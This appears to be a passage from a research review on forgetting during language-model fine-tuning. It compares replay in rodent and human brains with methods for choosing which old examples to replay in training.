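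The evidence is less clear on which subjects suffer most. During instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the questions on culture and 20.6% of those on general knowledge, but only 5.9% of those on science and technology. Harmon and colleagues found similar peaks in other models. However, their culture category contains only two tasks, recommending films and judging statements about sport, and their knowledge category includes counting objects. The prompts for the base models also included worked examples, while those for the instruction-tuned models did not, which may explain part of the drop.

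*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a different ranking after training on LIMO, a small set of mathematical reasoning examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lost 12% of its score in engineering and between 5 and 6% in physics and chemistry, but under 1% in mathematics and history. A Qwen model of similar size also did worst in engineering. Engineering questions require a lot of calculation, so these losses may reflect interference between related skills. The two rankings don't support a fixed list of subjects that models forget most easily.

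Some of the measured loss reflects answer format and prompting rather than lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put the right answer inside a Python program, or gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Using another language model to find such answers reduced the most extreme results but left the trends intact. The apparent forgetting was also much larger when they tested code-trained base models without worked examples in the prompt.

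### Losses that knowledge tests miss

Users also notice how a model answers. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) divide a model's behaviour into three groups in *CapTrack*. "Can" covers what the model is able to do with a good prompt, including knowledge, reasoning and handling other languages. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and at what length. "How" covers carrying out instructions, including formats, tool use, citations and conversations over several turns. They measured all three with 28 benchmarks before and after training seven instruction-tuned models on legal or medical material mixed with general data. The models were from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters.

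After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed this loss. Statistical tests for hidden losses may not help if nobody measures the affected ability.

The amount of forgetting depended heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, lowered them by about 2.5%. The DPO figure hardly changed when Thede and colleagues matched the training conditions. DPO could also reverse earlier losses. Instruction tuning on legal data reduced the Llama models' instruction following by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards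 cut the deficit to 1.7%. The ability was probably still in the weights, since it returned so readily.

Averages like these combine very different changes. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Llama models lost 4.3% on knowledge and skills but 29.4% on multilingual tests. The Gemma models' answers became 39% less wordy, and their willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 55%. Some models also refused fewer unsafe requests. A lawyer may well prefer shorter answers, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are trade-offs. Their 12.7% therefore measures unwanted drift in a broad sense and can't be compared directly with the share of forgotten questions in the table above. They found no consistent benefit from model size, unlike Harmon and colleagues.

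They also tested whether general training data would reduce the damage. For the medium-sized models, they replaced the legal mixture with an equally large sample of Tülu 3, an open collection of general instructions and preferences. Robustness to rephrased questions improved, but mathematics, reasoning and the refusal of unsafe requests got slightly worse. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects. This comparison is more controlled than the one between narrow and broad published models, and it gives less support to the idea that broad training data protects existing capabilities.

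It isn't a direct test of replay, though. Tülu 3 is general, but it isn't the material that Qwen, Gemma or Llama trained on, and the model being trained didn't write it. The Verilog experiment showed that unfamiliar general text can affect a model quite differently from the model's own old data.

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report much larger losses, some of them in the same models. They compared 19 fine-tuned models, including s1.1, LIMO and OpenThinker3, with their parent models and found an average drop of 33.2 points on general abilities. The average drop would be 23.7 points without two measures taken on three models that they trained themselves to estimate nutrients from English meal descriptions. When someone described a meal in another language, the share of answers in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. When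 the input had nothing to do with food, the share of answers that recognised this fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and the models usually invented a meal instead.

On problems in ten languages, the eight mathematics models used the right language's word for "answer" 50.2% of the time, down from 90.6%. The eight coding models fell from 86.1% to 62.5% on a reading test. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could still pick the right answer, and they tried to give credit for answers in the wrong format. Tang and colleagues gave more weight to whether the model did what the user asked. Both results can be right, because these models seem to have kept most of their factual knowledge while becoming much worse at using it as instructed.

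### The effect of the learning rate

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the severe forgetting in earlier studies to high learning rates. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on about 10,000 medical calculations from patient notes. For each model, they kept the version that did best on the new task and averaged its scores in instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

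| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |

With the lower learning rate, the model scored 2.4 points lower on the new task and 31 points higher on the old ones than with the higher rate. Many of the studies that reported severe losses used the higher rate or one four times as high. Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition models at a rate of 0.00001, ten times the lower rate in the table, for ten passes over 40,000 examples.

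Lin and colleagues support the result with a bound on the rise in the old loss:

rise in old loss ≤ k₁ × gain + k₂ × gain² × step size

Here the gain is the improvement on the new task, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For a given gain, a lower learning rate shrinks the second term but not the first, so it can reduce the bound but not bring it to zero. The actual loss could behave differently from this upper bound, but the experiments mostly agree with it.

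In the theory, the constants depend mainly on tokens the model gives a low probability, so Lin and colleagues tried giving those tokens less weight in the loss. At the higher learning rate, this raised the general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score by 1.7 points. None of the methods they tried eliminated forgetting completely, and they did not test larger models.

None of these runs used replay, and the 31-point difference came entirely from their learning rates. A developer who compares two replay mixtures at different learning rates could easily mistake an effect of the rate for an effect of the mixture.

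### Why laboratory sequences look worse

In the standard experiment, researchers train a model on separate tasks in a fixed order, typically 5 to 15 of them according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), and then retest its earlier abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) summarises two well-known results from such experiments. Luo and colleagues found that knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction tuning went on, and that they declined more in models with 7 billion weights than in those with 1 billion. The TRACE benchmark showed that training on a sequence of tasks can also damage instruction following and safety.

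Real pipelines usually have fewer stages and broader data than laboratory sequences, and some, such as Drayson's, already include replay. Laboratory studies also often test how well a model retains a task it learned one or two stages earlier from a single dataset, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge from pretraining, which appeared many times in many forms in the training data.

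*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports training the same small set of added weights on Welsh, images and medicine, in that order and in reverse. When Welsh came first, its improvement was gone by the end, with an error measure of 40.8 against 40.7 for the base model. When medicine came first, the model kept a little under half of its improvement in medicine. Yet general benchmarks finished at the base model's level, because the last training run repaired the damage from the image training. The model lost more of what it had newly learned than of its general ability, and how much new learning it kept depended on the order of the tasks.

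Surveys of published models may also understate forgetting. Developers test their models before release and presumably discard the runs that went badly. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that old benchmarks can hide forgetting, because a model may have seen their questions during pretraining. Many of the tests that Harmon and colleagues used are several years older than the models, so the models may have forgotten more of the rarer facts than the tests suggest.

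### Consequences for the strong thesis

Under the strong thesis, abilities that developers don't rehearse should eventually disappear. LIMO was trained on a small set of mathematical problems. It knew the answers to about 81% of the liberal arts questions before this training and lost 2.6% of all the questions. A defender of the thesis can fairly attribute the small loss to the short training. Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because its developers used a large amount of data, nearly all of it about code. It knew 73% of the liberal arts questions beforehand and lost 19.4% of all the questions, so it kept almost three-quarters of its knowledge of history, law and similar subjects. Some of the apparent loss was due to format.

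This evidence counts against the strong thesis at the amounts of training developers now use, but doesn't refute it. Nobody designed these runs to exclude old material, and the losses in OpenMath2 show how much a model can lose in narrow training. A proper test needs a known training mixture and an ability that is clearly absent from it.

The weak form of the thesis fits these results. But if a model typically loses the ability to answer 5 to 10% of the questions in a stage of post-training, even a perfect choice of replay can't save more than that on average. It could save much more of particular abilities, such as the multilingual skills of the Llama models. The same figures suggest that leaving a hazardous capability out of replay is unlikely to remove it, since an ordinary stage leaves most knowledge in place, and some of the knowledge that seems lost may still be in the model but inaccessible.

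## What does the brain replay, and does the choice decide what it remembers?

Animals also have to learn new things without losing old ones, and the same connections between their neurons serve many memories. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have recorded the brains of resting rats as they replay recent experiences. Some experiences are replayed far more often than others, so researchers can compare which ones were replayed with which ones the rat later remembered.

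### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explained this with a theory of two learning systems. The hippocampus can store an episode after a single experience. Each episode activates its own small set of neurons, so new memories mostly leave old ones alone. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses overlapping patterns of activity. The overlap helps it learn what many experiences have in common but also lets new learning interfere with old knowledge, so it has to learn slowly. In the theory, the hippocampus repeatedly reinstates recent episodes in the cortex, changing the cortical connections a little each time, until they can hold the memory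 without the hippocampus.

The theory was partly a response to the catastrophic interference that McCloskey and Cohen had found in small networks. A network trained only on penguins for a while may lose what it had learned about birds flying. If the penguins are mixed with robins and sparrows, training can find weights that suit all of them. In *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland and Goddard describe the hippocampus as replaying new episodes to the cortex between ongoing experiences, which lets the cortex generalise as it learns.

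Researchers still dispute parts of this account. In their review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) note disagreement over whether memories ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. They also cite evidence that consolidation, the process that stabilizes a memory, is faster when the brain already has related knowledge.

### How researchers detect replay

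Most of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another in the order of their spots. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells may fire in the same order, or in reverse. This replay event typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about 20 times faster than the original experience.

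Replay often coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, an oscillation of 140 to 250 cycles per second on top of a slower wave in the hippocampus's electrical signal. Ripples last roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds. They occur during sleep and when an awake animal pauses, for instance to eat.

To work out which route a rat is replaying, researchers measure how often each cell fires at each point on the track. They then divide the rest period into slices of about 10 milliseconds and calculate which location best explains the firing in each slice. If the locations form a path, the researchers repeat the calculation at least 100 times with the cells' identities shuffled. They count the path as replay only if it is more orderly than nearly all the shuffled ones.

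### Repetition, novelty and waking replay

Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, tested how repetition and familiarity affect replay. Four rats ran on two new tracks, with 16 laps on the first and one to eight on the second. After a two-hour rest, they returned to both tracks for about 15 minutes each and then rested again. The table gives averages over 19 sessions, and the sleep rates come from the first half hour of sleep.

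| | Track with 16 early laps | Track with 1 to 8 early laps |
|---|---|---|
| Waking replays, first visit | 53.1 | 9.5 |
| Sleep replays per minute afterwards | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Waking replays, second visit | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| Sleep replays per minute afterwards | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The more laps rats ran on a new track, the more they replayed it in sleep. On the second visit, when they spent equal time on both tracks, they replayed the less familiar one more. The number of waking replays predicted both results and on its own explained 55% of the variation in sleep replay, compared with 35% for time on the track. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of laps from those of time and reward, because every extra lap also added time and reward.

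In *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) found a similar link for individual trials. Mice alternated between the left and right arms of a figure-8 maze for water. The activity of their hippocampal neurons drifted steadily over a session, so a decoder could tell early runs from late ones even when the route was the same. Waking ripples, most of which occurred at the reward, usually replayed the current trial. The blocks of trials that the mice replayed most while awake were also the ones they replayed most in sleep afterwards (a correlation of 0.86 over 16 sessions). Sleep before the maze showed no such correlation.

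Yang and colleagues suggest that waking ripples tag experiences for later consolidation. But some other feature of a trial could have made its replay more likely both awake and asleep. The researchers compared trials in the same maze and session, which rules out large differences in novelty or reward, but they didn't test whether the mice remembered the tagged trials better.

### Weak memories and surprising rewards

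In people, replay seems to favour weakly learned memories. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) taught 24 people the names and parts of 15 invented satellites. After a memory test, the participants rested in a brain scanner while the researchers looked for each satellite's activity pattern in the hippocampus. The worse someone had remembered a satellite, the more its pattern reappeared (an average correlation of −0.145). In a second session 12 hours later, participants rested before the test, and the more a satellite was replayed, the better they remembered it (0.112).

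Both correlations are weak, and this kind of scanner is too slow to show individual replay events like those seen in rats. But the result seems to concern individual memories, since it disappeared when the researchers scrambled the labels of satellites within a category. Replay predicted improvement between the sessions only in participants who had slept. How often a satellite's pattern reappeared in the first session didn't predict how often it would in the second, so whatever determined which satellites were replayed most had changed by then.

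Many studies report more replay of rewarded experiences, but a reward is often also a surprise. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) designed a task to separate reward from surprise. Six rats foraged in a maze whose three arms gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits. The reward-prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a drink counts as 1 and later rewards are ignored, then once a rat knows the odds, a drink produces an error of 0.25 in the best arm and 0.75 in the worst.

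Roscow and colleagues fitted a learning model to each rat's choices over 22 daily sessions, during which the odds of reward changed twice. They then added up to 100 simulated replays between sessions. The model became significantly better at predicting the rats' next choices when it always replayed the choice with the largest recent error in predicted reward, whether the reward was higher or lower than predicted. Replaying choices at random or favouring rewarded ones did not significantly improve its predictions.

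That analysis infers replay from behaviour. The team also recorded neurons in the hippocampus and ventral striatum, a region involved in learning about reward, in three other rats. Within the striatum, the pairs of cells that reactivated most strongly at rest were more active together after less expected rewards. Pairs with one cell in each region reflected how much reward the rat expected, not the error in that prediction. The evidence for replay of surprises is therefore strongest outside the hippocampus.

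Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, also found that a reward's novelty affected replay more than its size did. After they moved a small reward to a new place, five rats replayed the paths leading to it more than the path from there to a familiar goal with ten times as much chocolate milk. The rats began to replay the most efficient new route an average of 16 trials before they settled on it, though the number varied widely.

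### Gain times need

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed a rule that would account for many of these preferences. An animal should first replay the memory that would most improve its future rewards:

priority = gain × need

Need is how often the animal can expect to be in the remembered situation again, with later visits counting for less. Gain is how much more reward it would collect per visit if the replay corrected its choice there. If the replay wouldn't change what the animal does, the gain is zero.

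Suppose a rat is at the entrance to a maze where some of the food has moved. These invented numbers show how the rule ranks three memories:

| Memory | Need | Gain | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fork just ahead, where the other arm is now slightly better | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A distant fork, where the other arm is now much better | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A corridor with only one way forward | 4 | 0 | 0 |

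The rat should replay the nearby fork first. Once it has corrected its choice there, the gain from replaying that fork drops to zero, so it should replay the distant fork next. It should never replay the corridor, even though it will walk through the corridor more often than it will reach either fork.

The rule also predicts the direction of replay. When a rat finds unexpected food, the gain is greatest for the last step before the food. After that update, the rat values the place where that step began, which raises the gain for the step leading there, so replay moves backwards along the route. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, which favours forward replay.

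Mattar and Daw worked out which memories would be most useful to replay in principle, but not how a brain could find them. This is a serious gap, because calculating the gain exactly requires knowing what an update will do before making it. Some data also conflict with their rule. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, point to rats that preferred one arm of a T-shaped maze but replayed the other more often. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found evidence that people use replay in two ways. Before a choice, participants replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, with no decision coming up, they replayed paths they had visited less often in the recent past. The second pattern looks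 more like maintaining old memories than preparing for the next decision.

### Does replay cause the remembering?

So far the evidence is mostly correlational, and a memory's importance could independently cause both replay and better recall. For example, in *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward* (Braun, Wimmer and Shohamy, 2018), people searched grid mazes for a gold coin and saw an unrelated object at each step. A day later, they remembered the objects closest to the coin best, and this effect was stronger if a longer rest had followed the maze. People tested after 15 minutes didn't show the effect. Replay during rest and sleep would explain these results, but the experiment didn't measure replay.

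Researchers can test causation by interfering with ripples. According to the review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, disrupting ripples in rodents during sleep after training impairs the reactivation of hippocampal cells and causes marked deficits in spatial memory. *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples* describes earlier work in which prolonging ripples improved memory performance and disturbing their late part reduced it.

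The results for waking ripples are less consistent. Shantanu Jadhav suppressed activity in the hippocampus of rats during ripples, according to a report on *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*. The rats had trouble learning a task that required spatial working memory, which holds information for immediate use, but showed no detectable problem with spatial reference memory, which holds facts that stay the same from trial to trial. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) found that disrupting waking ripples did not affect how well rats memorised locations. Waking ripples may matter for only some kinds of memory.

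All these interventions target ripples regardless of their content, so they can't show whether it matters what the brain replays. To test that, an experimenter has to change the content of the replay.

In targeted memory reactivation, people learn a set of items, each paired with a sound or smell, and the experimenter presents some of those cues again while they sleep. Carbone and Diekelmann (2024), in *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep*, describe it as a way to strengthen or bias the brain's natural reactivation. A rat study that Zhou and colleagues discuss provides more direct evidence that the cues change replay. The rats heard one sound when they ran left and another when they ran right. Playing one of the sounds during sleep shifted replay towards the direction paired with it for some time.

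*Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home* reports that people typically remember the cued items better than the uncued ones after the night. Because both sets belong to the same person and the same night, this is good evidence for the weak form of the thesis in brains, that more replay of a memory makes it more likely to survive. Cueing doesn't always help, though. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep*, Denis and Payne (2024) had 31 people study scenes containing either a neutral or an upsetting object. Cues during sleep improved memory only for the neutral objects. Perhaps the brain already replayed the upsetting objects so much that extra replay couldn't help.

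Cueing experiments provide little evidence for the strong form. The brain may still rehearse uncued items by replaying them on its own. A difference between cued and uncued items could also mean that the cued ones gained, the uncued ones lost, or both, and telling these apart requires a comparison with sleep without cues. Yang and colleagues cite human recordings in which people forgot items whose brain patterns did not reappear in sleep. The strong form predicts this, but the items may have been poorly learned to begin with.

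### When rehearsal harms related memories

Rehearsing one thing can actively worsen memory for another. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork demonstrated this in 1994 with a procedure that psychologists still use. People study pairs of categories and examples, then practise recalling half of the examples from half of the categories, with prompts such as "FOOD–B__". After a short delay, they try to recall everything. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition* gives these examples of the three types of item:

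| Item | Practice | Later recall |
|---|---|---|
| FOOD–BREAD | Practised | Best |
| DRINKS–SCOTCH | Unpractised, from an unpractised category | Middle |
| FOOD–CHERRY | Unpractised, from a practised category | Worst |

Neither Scotch nor cherry received any practice, so lack of rehearsal can't explain the difference between them. Cherry did worse because the participants had practised another food. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. The review *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* cites a meta-analysis that found it with many different materials and procedures. Researchers have also reported it in eyewitness and autobiographical memory.

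Researchers disagree about the cause. According to the inhibition account, cherry competes with bread during practice, so the brain suppresses cherry, and the suppression lasts. According to the blocking account, practice strengthens the link between "food" and "bread", so bread comes to mind first and gets in the way, while the memory of cherry is unchanged. Inhibition should therefore make cherry harder to recall with any cue, whereas blocking should leave it as easy to recall as before when the cue is unrelated to food.

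Researchers have looked for evidence that only one account could explain. Inhibition theorists argued that how much memory for cherry worsened should not depend on how much memory for bread improved, and they cited the lack of a correlation between the two across people. Raaijmakers simulated a memory model with no inhibition and found that it wouldn't produce a significant correlation either (*On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, 2016).

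Inhibition should also cause the most forgetting in strong competitors, because they interfere most. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* found more forgetting of strongly remembered items than of moderately remembered ones. But *Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting* (2025) found clear forgetting of moderate competitors, and forgetting of strong ones only in people who were good at inhibition. Retrieval-induced forgetting is much better established than its mechanism.

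In both accounts, the item may still be in memory after recall fails, so this is probably a loss of access. It loosely resembles the earlier two-weight example, in which replaying skill A made skill B decline faster. But the people in these experiments deliberately searched their memories while awake, and were usually tested soon afterwards, so the results don't show that replay in sleep does the same harm. They are still a reason to test the skills closest to the replayed material, since those could end up worse than unrelated skills.

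### Replay without ripples or a priority signal

Many studies look for replay only during ripples, which may bias what they find. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, searched for replay by its content alone. They identified 6,580 replays in recordings of three rats looking for chocolate in a square arena with movable barriers. About 20% of the replays that occurred while the rats were eating or drinking came with neither a ripple nor a general burst of firing. If ripples and bursts were independent, only about 9% of replays should have lacked both.

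Ripples also tended to occur when the replayed path crossed particular parts of the arena, wherever the rat was. These areas changed when the barriers moved. Widloski and Foster propose that ripples mark a subset of replays for broadcast to the rest of the brain. If so, researchers need to explain both what the hippocampus replays and which replays reach the cortex. Disrupting ripples might then block the broadcast while leaving much of the replay intact. The study didn't test whether rats remember experiences better when a ripple accompanies their replay, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

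Zhou and colleagues question whether the brain ranks memories for replay. In their model, CMR-replay, a network links each item to its context, a fading record of what came before it. The model learns rewarded or novel items at a higher rate, so their links are stronger. At rest, one item becomes active and brings back its context, which makes related items likely to become active next. This chain has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. The model never calculates how useful a memory would be, yet it replays rewarded items more than neutral ones and reproduces the usual shift from forward replay before a run to backward replay after it.

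With this mechanism alone, strong memories would be replayed most, grow stronger as a result and crowd out the rest. The model prevents this by making items that were very active during learning less likely to start a replay. This suppression also lets the model reproduce the decline in replay as a track becomes familiar. But Zhou and colleagues added it without modelling the biology behind it, and they compared the model with experiments on general patterns, not exact numbers. Their results show that many of the known effects can arise without a separate priority signal, but not that the brain lacks one.

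If they are right, selection happens largely during learning, and replay carries it out later. Strong encoding could then cause both frequent replay and good memory, which is another reason to give cueing experiments more weight than correlations. Replay would still have its own effect, because in the model it changes the links between items and contexts.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

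New learning can interfere with old in both brains and language models, and mixing old and new material should help both. Replay can also pass knowledge from one network to another. Zhou and colleagues trained an untrained copy of their model only on sequences that a trained copy had replayed in simulated sleep, and the new copy learned the order of the original experience. Self-generated replay in language models works in much the same way.

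The replayed material doesn't have to be an exact recording in either case. In *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, Barry and Love (2022) taught an image-recognition network ten new categories. Between rounds of training, the network practised on invented internal patterns typical of each category, which improved its recognition of new photographs. They then added a second network that learned by trial and error what to replay, and it favoured the categories the first network had learned least well. Researchers have tried similar rules for choosing what to replay in language models, but the developer decides whether to use one.

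An animal's brain prioritizes what to replay using signals from the animal's own experience, such as surprise, novelty and the weakness of a memory. In most language-model training, people set the mixture in advance, for example as 20% mathematics and 10% conversation. They can include material they expect to need later, such as refusals of rare but dangerous requests, even if nothing in the current training makes it surprising or rewarding. A developer therefore can't choose a mixture from evidence about what rats replay.

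The purpose of replay also differs. In most of the animal experiments, the brain replays things it has just learned, and the open question is which of these new memories will last. Developers use replay mainly to protect old abilities from new training. The human preference for less recently visited paths is closer to this use, but those paths were part of the same experiment. Barry and Love wrote in 2022 that no empirical evidence had yet shown that replay saves animals from catastrophic forgetting. Replay in brains is therefore weak support for the claim that a language model will lose whatever it doesn't rehearse.

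A rat can replay a past trial only from its own memory, including any errors, whereas a developer with access to the pretraining collection can draw fresh examples from it. A developer who relies on self-generated replay is closer to the rat's position. A skill that is already rare in the model's own text may become rarer each time the model generates replay material for another stage.

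## Does it matter which examples are replayed?

A developer who can replay only a small part of the old data can choose examples at random or rank them by a score. Random sampling takes almost no computation, whereas scoring uses computation that could have gone into replaying more examples, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same total computation. *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Prabhu and colleagues in which no continual-learning method beat random replay when total computation was equal.

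Training on an example takes a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Bai and colleagues count the forward pass as half the compute of the backward pass, so scoring an example with one forward pass takes a third as much compute as training on it. With enough compute to train on 30 random old examples, a developer could instead score 36, which takes as much compute as training on 12, and then train on the better 18. The ranking helps only if those 18 examples protect the model's capabilities better than 30 random ones would.

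### Two older scoring rules

Prioritised replay became well known through programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. DQN, a system that learned dozens of Atari games, stored its last million moves and replayed each about eight times on average, choosing at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made it replay a move more often if the result had been surprising. Their score is the temporal-difference error:

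δ = reward + γ × predicted value of the next situation − predicted value of the move

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. The chance of replaying move i is then:

P(i) = pᵢ^α / (sum of p^α over all stored moves), where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant

With α = 0 the choice is random, and a larger α favours big errors more strongly. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 for this version. If three moves have errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their chances of being replayed are then about 17%, 33% and 50%. Prioritised replay beat random replay on 41 of 49 games.

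Schaul and colleagues wanted their program to learn each game faster, not to protect old skills, but they noticed a problem that also applies to retention. If the program always replays the move with the largest error and updates a move's score only when it replays that move, a move with a small initial error may leave the memory without ever being replayed. To address this, their formula gives every stored move some chance of being replayed.

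Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues proposed maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) in 2019 for networks that learn one task after another. MIR draws a random set of old examples, takes a trial gradient step on the new data, and scores each old example:

score = loss after the trial step − loss before it

The network then replays the examples with the highest scores. For a small step, the score is roughly −η × (g_old · g_new), so MIR tends to select the old examples whose gradients conflict most with the new task's gradient.

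Selecting examples by how high their loss is can give different results from selecting them by how much their loss has risen. A random serial number in an old document has a high loss before and after fine-tuning, because no model could predict it, so only the first rule would select it. Measuring the rise takes more compute. Bai and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive version of MIR, which compares each example's current loss with a stored value from before fine-tuning. At equal compute, it did no better than random replay.

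### Three rules for language models

Bai and colleagues' own method estimates the damage for whole groups of examples, which avoids the extra computation of scoring each one. They call an old example "collateral damage" if the model got it right before fine-tuning and now gets it wrong. They sort the old data into bins, for instance by language or by the original model's loss, and replay a random sample. Training on that sample already produces the model's current predictions, so comparing them with the original model's stored predictions needs no extra forward pass. Each bin's damage rate is the number of damaged examples divided by the number replayed so far. They then sample each bin in proportion to its damage rate and its share of the data. If two bins of equal size have damage rates of 20% and 5%, the method replays four times as many examples from the more damaged bin.

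Bai and colleagues tested this method on three small, older models, one each for text classification, question answering and translation into English. The translation model already handled about 50 languages and had to learn Danish. In all three cases, the method gave a better trade-off between old and new tasks than random replay at equal compute, and damaged examples made up at least twice as large a share of the examples it replayed. They show these gains only as curves, so their size is hard to compare with other results.

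In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) store the examples that most surprise the model. Before training on each new dataset, they compute the model's average loss per token on every example and keep those with the highest loss. Each task gets an equal share of the storage, and later replay draws from the stored examples at random. The method needs one extra forward pass over each dataset, and the developer must know where one task ends and the next begins. Hazard and colleagues were partly inspired by evidence that brains favour surprising events. They also cite two earlier comparisons, one of them with language models, in which storing the most surprising examples worked poorly.

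Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow instead from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how fast he forgot nonsense syllables. They give each old example a memory strength that starts at 1 and decays at every step:

new strength = old strength × e^(−h), where h = (baseline decay + an amount that grows with the loss) / stability

Replaying an example resets its strength to 1 and increases its stability, so it decays more slowly. The chance of replay is proportional to 1 / strength^ζ, where a higher ζ makes weak examples more likely to be chosen. With h = 0.1, an example's strength falls to 0.37 after ten steps. If ζ = 1, it is then 2.7 times as likely to be replayed as an example that was just replayed. Replay sessions also become less frequent over time, and the replay share shrinks. The method adds 3 to 5% to the training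 time. Lu and colleagues calculate strength as an estimate. They don't measure what the model remembers or assume that language models forget as people do.

### How much selection adds to random replay

The table gives the average percentage accuracy at the end of several task sequences. The results for Lu and colleagues' method come from the version that changes only which examples the model replays.

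| Experiment | No replay | Replay without ranking | Replay with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and colleagues, T5, 15 tasks | 4.2 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Hazard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, 15 tasks | 22.9 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, 3 tasks | 52.1 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, 11 tasks | 67.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |

In the first row, replay added about 69 points, and ranking the examples by surprise added less than one more. (The score without replay comes from an earlier study, so the 69 points are approximate.) Part of the benefit of replay may come from reminding the model which answer words each task expects. Llama scored only 1% before training on any of the tasks, which suggests that a model gets almost no credit until it has learned the right labels.

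Hazard and colleagues' main comparison shows a larger gain from choosing examples by surprise, 72.1% against 69.1% for random replay. But the random replay did not reserve equal storage for each task. In a later test, they stored 300 examples and replayed one for every two new ones. Random storage without equal shares scored 71.0%. Giving each task an equal share and adding its examples after training on it raised this to 73.4%, and choosing by surprise raised it to 74.2%. So equal shares and the change in timing together helped more than choosing by surprise. Averaging the model's weights over recent steps also helped more than surprise, reaching 74.8% with random replay.

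The advantage of selecting examples by surprise grew to 1.7 points when the model replayed only one old example for every 16 new ones, but it disappeared in a separate test with just 150 stored examples, so limiting replay and limiting storage had different effects. The 18-point gain for Llama is by far the largest, but that preliminary test used only one task order and repeated the main set-up, in which random replay did not give each task an equal share. Much of the gain could come from better balance between tasks.

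In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, ranking added about as much as replay itself, because the models had forgotten less to begin with. Across three models on the three-task sequence, plain replay added 0.5 to 0.7 points and ranking added another 0.4 to 1.0. Their complete method did better, at 54.5% for Qwen on three tasks and 75.0% on eleven, but it also changes when and how much the model replays. Differences of a point or two call for caution, because Lu and colleagues report both 78.9% and 75.9% retention for what appears to be the same test with 2,048 stored examples.

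A poor choice of examples can lower accuracy much more than a good choice raises it. Hazard and colleagues also tried ranking examples by the model's surprise at the correct label alone, instead of at the whole text. Accuracy on the 15 tasks fell to 61.2%, nearly 8 points below their ordinary random replay. They think examples from a few surprising classes filled the storage, so other classes were never stored. The runs with the two surprise scores differed in what the model replayed and ended 11 points apart, which supports the weak form of the thesis.

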